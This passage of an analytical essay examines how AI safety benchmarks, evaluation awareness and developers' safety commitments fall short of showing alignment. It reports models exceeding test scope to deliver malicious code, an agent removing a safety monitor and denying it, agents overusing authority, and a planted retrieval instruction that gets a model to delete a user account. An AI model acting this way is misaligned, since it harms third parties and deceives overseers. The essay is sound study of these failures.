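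Another commenter, shash42, objected that the correlations describe past models more than they describe the benchmarks. More capable models tend to be newer, so their developers may also have given them more safety training. If developers started removing knowledge of weapons from their best models, the correlation for WMDP could turn positive even though the test hadn't changed. Someone could also lower a benchmark's correlation by choosing which models to include. Again, adamk agreed and called correlations a "practical starting point" that researchers should recalculate as training methods change.

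These concessions limit the study's conclusions. Its figures describe models from 2024 and earlier, which today's models far surpass. A low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good, since one that scored models by flipping coins would have a correlation near zero. Nor does a high correlation show that a benchmark fails to protect against a harm. Showing that would require a model that scores well and still causes the harm. The study does establish that a higher score on many of these tests was weak evidence that anyone had worked specifically on safety.

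### Tests with the same name

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, extended this kind of comparison to 53 models and 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety. They grouped benchmarks that are supposed to measure the same thing, such as bias or refusal, and checked whether the benchmarks in each group ranked the models similarly. Agreement was often weak among the safety benchmarks. This doesn't prove that any particular test is bad, since "bias" can cover several different faults. But when a company reports a score on one bias benchmark, its customers learn little about how the model would do on another.

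Accuracy on BBQ, a bias benchmark, ranked models more like reasoning tests did than like other bias tests did. Desai and colleagues found that it is often the only bias result companies report for new commercial models.

Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers score the answers. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) compared five benchmarks whose lists of harms all derive from the usage policies of large AI companies. They collected answers from 13 open models and scored every answer by all five benchmarks' methods. The table gives the results for one set of questions, from the benchmark ForbiddenQuestions, with the same answers in every row.

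| Scoring method | What counts against the model | Unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | giving some kind of answer | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | not refusing, and being specific and convincing | 45% |
| HarmEval | raising an ethical concern | 35% |
| HEx-PHI | complying with a request that breaks policy | 29% |
| JailbreakBench | giving specific harmful details | 12% |

Changing the scoring method changed a model's unsafe rate more than changing the questions did, although Khan and Hadfield-Menell call this comparison suggestive because they tested few models. The safest and least safe models kept their ranks under most combinations of questions and scoring methods, but those in the middle did not, and one model adapted for finance ranged across nine of the thirteen positions. Benchmark results agreed fairly well on concrete harms such as fraud, but poorly on privacy, political campaigning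 and hate.

A score for "refusing harmful requests" also assumes that models have one general tendency to refuse. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) points out that HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, can measure such a tendency only if it exists. Of the safety benchmarks reviewed in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), only 38 percent base their definitions on an established framework, a regulation or a social standard, and 68 percent test a single exchange, although people use AI systems for long conversations and tasks. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a review of 445 articles about AI benchmarks in general, of which only 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

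### Models that recognize a test

Even a well-designed benchmark measures only how a model behaves during testing. Katharina Deckenbach and colleagues trained models on texts that describe how evaluations work. Großmann (2026) reports in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that these models then refused harmful prompts more often on safety benchmarks, and interprets this as a sign that recognizing a test can inflate a model's safety score.

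In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well models could attack a simulated computer network while they had real internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says its model Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the permitted scope in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organizations. In the worst run, it tried to slip malicious code into a stranger's software project. AISI (2026) says no real-world harm resulted.

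In October AISI published *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a study of whether other models would do the same. The study tested eight models in 100 new simulated scenarios and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. It also replayed the July incident, with other models taking over at the moment before Mythos 5 submitted its code and a simulator supplying the responses. In the table, the Opus and Mythos models are Anthropic's and the GPT models are OpenAI's.

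| Model | Attempts in the new scenarios | Continued the attack in the replay? | Main reason given for holding back in the new scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | yes | practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | result left out | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | yes | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | yes | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | yes | out of scope or harmful |
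| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | yes | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | no | out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | yes | practical obstacles |

Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 did much better in the new scenarios. But their written reasoning also raised the possibility that the task was a test of their alignment far more often than Mythos 5's, which did so in only 2 percent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore write that they cannot confidently credit the improvement to better alignment.

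There is a reasonable case that the improvement is real. Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The reasons the models gave for stopping fit this explanation. Mythos 5 mostly stopped when something blocked it, while its successors mostly stopped because they judged the attack off limits. A model that is cautious in tests might also be cautious in real work if it often mistakes real work for a test.

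The replay weakens that case. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 almost never attacked in the new scenarios, but both frequently continued an attack already under way. When asked separately, they said the attack would harm a real person. Inheriting someone else's half-finished plan is a harder test, but it is realistic because agents on long tasks routinely continue from a summary of earlier work. Opus 5.5 did not attack in either experiment, which is the best evidence for progress, but Järviniemi and colleagues think its greater suspicion of being tested may partly explain this. The ETHICS benchmark would not reveal the gap between the other two models' answers and actions, because it tests only whether a model can recognize a wrong.

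A model can also behave worse when it suspects a simulation. In July, Mythos 5 treated the real developer as a character in the exercise. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 percent of runs that its tools were returning invented results, so its 32 percent may overstate what it would do on the real internet. A score can therefore be too high or too low, depending on how the model interprets the test.

Researchers could learn more by changing whether a model believes it is being tested while keeping the task the same. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post from November, criticizes Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 for giving little or no estimate of how this belief affects the model's behavior. When Anthropic examined the model's internal workings during its own behavioral audits, it found signs in 43 percent of the transcripts that awareness of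 a test had shaped something the model chose to do, up from 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. The figures don't show whether this awareness made those choices better or worse.

### Which warning signs apply

Safety benchmarks show several of the signs seen in the older cases. A benchmark sets a condition on a model's output, not on the process that produces it. A contrived model could therefore get a perfect score by refusing every request that looks like a test question, while helping with all others, including harmful ones. A contrived example can be a false alarm, as with indistinguishability obfuscation, so it matters whether ordinary models do anything similar. Deckenbach's result suggests that training can push them toward this behavior, and descriptions of benchmarks are easy to find in the public text that developers train on. Nobody has yet shown that a model on the market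 owes its safety scores mainly to recognizing tests.

Benchmarks also depend on a guess, much as k-anonymity depended on a guess about what an attacker knew. Testers assume that the model can't distinguish a test from real use, but the newest models often can. Fixed lists of harmful requests reflect the dangers their designers already had in mind.

Outside checking of alignment research seems to be uncommon. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, looked at ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, audit or attack on its main claim, though this is a small sample read by one person. The July incident is an exception, because AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis, and AISI is giving the transcripts to METR, an independent testing organization, for further review.

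## Weakened definitions of alignment, 2023 to 2026

The strong goal of AI alignment is a system that reliably does what people intend or value in every situation it meets. No developer can show that a system meets this goal, and several recent papers argue that certifying alignment is mathematically impossible. Developers work to weaker standards, which require a model to refuse harmful requests, follow instructions, conform to a published specification, or pass an assessment before release.

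### What the impossibility results prove

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) gives the broadest result, which is that no checker can read the code of any given AI program and always answer correctly whether it is aligned. If such a checker existed, someone could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of the verdict, misbehaving if the answer is "aligned" and behaving perfectly if the answer is "misaligned". The checker would be wrong either way, so it cannot exist. Computer scientists call a question like this undecidable. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result to every question about what programs compute, unless the answer is the same for all programs.

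A program written to defy its own checker is as contrived as the pair of programs that ruled out virtual black-box obfuscation. The theorem leaves open whether a checker could handle the systems people build. *No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) notes that today's language models, strictly speaking, fall outside the theorem because they take in a limited amount of text and calculate with limited precision. In principle, someone could check such a model by trying every input, but even a prompt of 20 characters, at 8 bits each, has about 10⁴⁸ possible values, which is too many to try.

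For these models Agarwal relies on a different result, a 2017 proof that checking even simple properties of a common kind of neural network is NP-complete. These networks consist of units that pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Each unit is therefore either on or off, and n units can have up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns. The network follows a linear formula within each pattern, but a checker may have to work through an enormous number of patterns. Großmann lists similar results for other kinds of network, and adds that they describe the worst case and don't make every property of every system hard to check. Finding an optimal k-anonymization is also NP-hard, but a program still found optimal solutions for real census data.

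The remaining result is that if two systems give the same answers on every test, a tester has to pass both or fail both, even if one of them misbehaves elsewhere. Agarwal illustrates this with a classifier that takes a number x between 0 and 1 and answers 1 if x is above a threshold θ. The classifier counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Thresholds of 0.04 (aligned) and 0.06 (misaligned) give different answers only for inputs between those two values, so a tester who tries 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 can't tell them apart.

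This example is weaker than it looks because the tester knows that the limit is 0.05 and can try x = 0.05. An answer of 1 proves that θ is below 0.05, and an answer of 0 proves that it is 0.05 or more, so one test settles every case except a threshold of exactly 0.05. Agarwal's general bound avoids this problem by letting the limit move after the tester has chosen the inputs.

The argument holds for a system whose workings are unknown, since it might misbehave on a single input that nobody tried. But a checker can also read the numbers inside a network. Robustness certificates use this approach to cover infinitely many altered images without testing each one.

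Agarwal tried a checker of this kind on a tiny network with two inputs and 32 units, trained to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a square region. The checker certified parts covering up to 49 percent of the square but reached no verdict on larger parts. These results are better evidence that the checker's bounds are loose than that the impossibility result is correct, although the paper presents them as confirming it. Thirty-two units can divide a square into at most 529 pieces, and a computer could check all of them exactly in a moment. The network was also only 95 percent accurate, so its output may have fallen below 0.5 somewhere in the square.

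Agarwal argues that the results together mean no checker can always pass aligned systems, never pass misaligned ones, and finish in a reasonable time. A checker that meets only two of these conditions can still be useful.

| What the checker gives up | Example | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | solvers that work through every case | an exact answer for small networks and simple rules |
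| Full coverage | programs that carry limits from layer to layer | a proof for every input in a stated region |
| Certainty | benchmarks, human ratings, staged attacks | an estimate of how often the system fails |

Nearly all the evidence about large language models is of the kind in the last row. If a model passes n independent tests without a failure, a tester can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Supporting a rate below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 clean tests, and supporting one below 1 in a billion takes about three billion. The calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model behaves the same in both. The second assumption is doubtful for models that recognize tests.

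Navaie accepts that no finite set of tests can give comprehensive assurance about a general-purpose system, and compares such testing to structured drug trials, which can't cover every patient but still make claims about a drug more reliable and easier to challenge.

### Refusing harmful requests

Developers have long trained chatbots to refuse requests for harmful text, and they score a model by how often it refuses malicious requests and complies with harmless ones. Li and Zhao (2026) argue in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* that this scoring doesn't suit agents, which delete files, send messages and move money. Instructions for making a poison are dangerous whoever asks for them, but whether deleting an account is harmful depends on whether the user authorized it, which the command itself doesn't show.

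They propose asking three separate questions about an action. Did it accomplish what the user intended? Did it stay within the authority the user granted? Was it free of instructions planted by someone else? In symbols, the condition on authority is

auth(a) ⊆ A,

where auth(a) is the authority that action a uses and A is the authority the user granted. The usual score depends only on whether the agent refused and whether the request was malicious, so auth(a) never enters the calculation.

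Suppose a user asks an agent to delete old drafts from one folder and grants it access only to that folder. The agent can choose between a tool limited to the folder and one that can delete anything in the account.

| What the agent does | Refuse-or-comply score | Did the task? | Stayed within its authority? |
|---|---|---|---|
| deletes the drafts with the folder tool | 1 | yes | yes |
| deletes the drafts with the account-wide tool | 1 | yes | no |
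| refuses | 0 | no | yes |

The first two actions get the same score, and no scoring rule of this form can separate them. Li and Zhao report that this kind of overreach is common even without an attack. In one study they cite, frontier models used only the minimum necessary authority throughout on fewer than 15 percent of requests. Broad tools often require fewer details than narrow ones, which makes them easier to choose.

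A model trained to refuse attacks can score well on a benchmark and still behave worse than the original model. In one paper's main example, a developer trains a model to reject planted instructions, and it rejects more than 90 percent of the attacks on a standard benchmark. The developer then gives it a tool for deleting user accounts. A document that the model retrieves contains an instruction to demonstrate the tool, as part of quality testing, by removing user 7731. The original model refuses. The specially trained model has learned to react to suspicious words, and the instruction contains none, so it deletes the account. It does so in 78 percent of attacks of this type.

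A high refusal score does not show that an agent is safe, because realistic systems score well and still take actions that nobody authorized. The score remains a reasonable measure for harmful text, because refusing withholds the text itself.

Li and Zhao go further and claim that training can't make an agent stay within its authority, because the text it reads doesn't contain its permissions. This claim is too strong. A developer can write the permissions into the agent's instructions, and in their own example the model without special training refused to delete the account. Their remedy doesn't depend on the claim, however. They want ordinary software outside the model to check each action against a list of permissions, which would protect user 7731 whatever the model decided. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to write that list for open-ended tasks.

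### Following instructions and following a rulebook

A model that does exactly what its user asks can still do something the user would never want, because instructions leave most things unsaid. Großmann describes METR's investigation of a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One agent noted that an "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope", but continued because the task was otherwise impossible and other agents were doing the same. The agent was still trying to complete its task, though it had correctly recognized that the people who set the task did not intend the attack.

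As a definition of alignment, instruction-following has the same weakness as the quasi-identifier in k-anonymity. A hospital had to list in advance every field an outsider might know, and a user would have to list in advance everything an agent must not do. Instruction-following works well for small tasks whose results the user can inspect, but an agent could meet the definition and still cause harm that the user had not thought to forbid.

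OpenAI rewrote the Model Spec, its rulebook for its models, on 29 October 2026, partly to deal with this problem. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that as models take more consequential actions, they need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. The new Spec has five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

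In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new Model Spec with the previous version line by line. He quotes a passage in which OpenAI writes that a model that follows instructions only literally "fails to use its capabilities where they are most needed". OpenAI also warns there that a model that privately decides what someone really wants may become paternalistic. A model should therefore point out consequences that a user may have overlooked, but leave the decision to the user.

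Another new rule requires a model to treat the side effects of its actions as real, even if the task looks like a simulation or a test, unless someone explicitly says otherwise. This addresses the fault seen in July, when Mythos 5 treated a real developer as a character in an exercise. But OpenAI also moved its general rule about controlling side effects from the highest level of authority, which users can't override, to one they can override. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though according to an AI model he consulted, it would make no practical difference.

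It is hard to tell whether meeting the Spec would make a model safe, because no model meets it. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI admitted its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document. A week earlier, the company had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it. The agent failed to meet the Spec, so its behavior doesn't show that the Spec is too weak.

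"Faithfulness to human intent" is close to the strong goal itself, so a model that fully achieved it would probably protect people, whereas a dataset could meet k-anonymity without protecting them. But nobody can check faithfulness by counting, as a hospital can check k-anonymity by counting matching rows. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't show what a model should do when two of the values conflict. In those cases, two careful reviewers could disagree about whether a model had followed the Spec, and OpenAI could claim that it had without anyone being able to prove otherwise.

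### Passing an assessment

Before releasing a model, developers test it and publish the results. Agarwal examines several claims based on such tests, including OpenAI's 2023 statement that GPT-4 was 82 percent less likely than its predecessor to produce disallowed content. The claim was accurate for the prompts OpenAI tried, but it did not guarantee how the model would respond to others.

A test also defines safety only once someone decides which results would stop a release. If a company publishes its results but releases the model whatever they are, every model passes. The largest developers have therefore published safety frameworks, which state in advance what they will do if a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. These commitments in effect define "safe enough to continue", and the companies have changed them several times.

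### Commitments that a company can rewrite

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed the company to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. In May 2025, shortly before it first applied its stricter safeguards to a model, Anthropic narrowed the security standard they included. The standard no longer required protecting a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, from theft by employees who could already access the systems that process them. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, objected that Anthropic had weakened the requirement just before it had to meet it.

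Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped the promise to pause regardless of what competitors did. Anthropic would now consider a delay if it was leading the race and judged the risk of catastrophe to be significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that stopping while competitors raced ahead would help nobody. In place of the old promise, the company committed to publishing regular risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals. Chris Painter of METR welcomed the greater openness, but warned that without fixed thresholds the danger could rise gradually without ever setting off an alarm.

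Kaplan's argument is serious, because a pause by the most careful developer could leave less careful ones ahead. But Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, and a promise to pause matters only when the developer would lose something by pausing.

The newer commitments are easier to track. Anthropic (2026) lists three more versions of the policy that took effect between 29 April and 8 July 2026, each with a marked-up copy showing the changes. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* details the company's goal of building an internal method for finding ways past its chemical and biological weapons safeguards. The method had to be at least as good as the combined efforts of the outsiders Anthropic pays to do this. The company finished on 6 October, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with several months of outside findings. The goal was specific and had a deadline,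 but Anthropic itself judged whether it had succeeded.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework changed in a similar direction. The first version, from December 2023, allowed the company to release a model only if its remaining risk was "medium" or lower in every category it tracked. The April 2025 version requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm, and it no longer tracks persuasion as a category. OpenAI also wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The company said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and make sure the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, accused the company of quietly reducing its commitments, because its list of changes did not mention dropping a requirement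 to test fine-tuned versions of its models.

A company that can rewrite a commitment before breaking it can always truthfully say that it keeps its commitments, so its compliance is poor evidence of safety, even if every change had a good reason. Researchers could not rewrite k-anonymity in this way. Once Sweeney had published the definition, anyone could check a table against it, and later researchers had to give their weaker or stronger versions new names.

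Flexible commitments can still lead a company to hold back a model. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it would delay its next model for six weeks to develop new protections. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes chief executive Dario Amodei as saying the delay could be longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company was facing mounting criticism from AI safety advocates and that its shares rose on the news. The delay therefore doesn't show what Anthropic would do if waiting were expensive, and the company decides for itself what counts as "satisfied". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants the law to settle such questions by requiring outside testing and letting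 the government block risky training.

For now, the US government relies on voluntary promises. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September, six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Reuters reported on 3 December that the minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027. For at least a month, auditors will have no common standard and can mainly check whether a company follows its own rules. Hiring them early is sensible if they use the time to learn how the companies work, but a company that advertised an audit from that month as proof of safety would be overstating what the audit showed. Standards for internal controls also cover how a company manages risk, not whether its models are aligned.

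### The case for attainable definitions

Semantic security and indistinguishability obfuscation both replaced ideals that were impractical or impossible, and both proved valuable. The impossibility of certifying alignment in general therefore does not justify dismissing every weaker standard.

Developers can still prove narrow properties if they design a system with the proof in mind. Melo and colleagues suggest adding a filter after the model. A separate program checks every output, and if one fails, the system substitutes a harmless reply that is known to pass. The combined system's output then always passes the check, however unpredictable the model is, as long as the model and the checker always finish running. The same idea can limit an agent to one folder or a payment system to $100 a day, and an engineer can verify such limits without understanding the model.

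The guarantee depends on the judge's accuracy, and nobody can write a judge that identifies harmful advice exactly. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that, with agents, a judge that approves each step separately may approve a series of steps that together do harm. Großmann discusses a more ambitious proposal from 2024, Guaranteed Safe AI, which would prove safety using a mathematical model of the world. Its guarantee would fail wherever that model was wrong, and a model of an open, changing society is likely to be wrong somewhere.

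Developers can also combine several imperfect safeguards. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares one safeguard that fails 1 percent of the time with ten that each fail 10 percent of the time. If the ten fail independently, and harm occurs only when all ten fail, the chance of harm is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. No single method could plausibly be that reliable, which is why nuclear power plants also use layers of protection.

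But if all ten fail in exactly the same situations, the chance of harm is still 10 percent, ten times higher than with the single better safeguard. Even if a shared weakness defeats every safeguard in only 1 percent of situations, the chance of harm is at least 1 percent, a hundred million times higher than if the safeguards failed independently. Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques against seven ways they might fail, and tentatively concluded that many of the failures are shared. Their analysis is theoretical, so it doesn't estimate the real overlap. It suggests that a new safeguard is more useful if it fails in different situations from the old ones, even if it is less reliable by itself.

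Approximate alignment may also be good enough. People use cars, medicines and human employees that sometimes fail, and a model that does what its user wants 99.9 percent of the time can be very useful. Großmann agrees that many applications don't need perfection but argues that rare failures accumulate. A system that fails once in a million uses fails a thousand times a day if people use it a billion times a day. A failure can also spread if an agent copies itself or passes its mistake to other agents, and competition may favor systems that put performance ahead of alignment.

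How much these failures matter depends on the harm they cause. A thousand badly worded emails a day are a nuisance that people can correct, but a thousand attacks a day on strangers' software would be intolerable. If nobody could reverse the harm, even one failure might be too many. The defense of approximate alignment is therefore strong for small, reversible failures but weak for catastrophic ones, because the failure rate would have to be far lower than any feasible number of tests could demonstrate.

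### How far the comparison with k-anonymity goes

Like k-anonymity, alignment standards have a problem with composition. Großmann cites research showing that someone can combine individually harmless answers from a model into harmful information, much as Alice's employer combined two harmless tables. Similarly, in one study Großmann describes, teams of agents met business goals better than single agents but followed ethical principles less well. None of this research shows that the individual agents were fully aligned, so it is weaker evidence than the attack on the two hospitals' tables, which did satisfy k-anonymity.

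AI alignment differs from k-anonymity in other ways. A model may behave differently because someone is testing it, which a table cannot do, so the threat model for an alignment test has to include the model itself. A company can retrain or withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but nobody can recall a published table. Models whose weights are freely available for download are more like the table in this respect.

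Data holders have also been able to use differential privacy since 2006. AI developers have no comparable alternative, because nobody has written a definition of alignment that covers the original concern and that engineers can prove a large model satisfies. This partly excuses developers for using weak definitions, but not for presenting them as stronger than they are.
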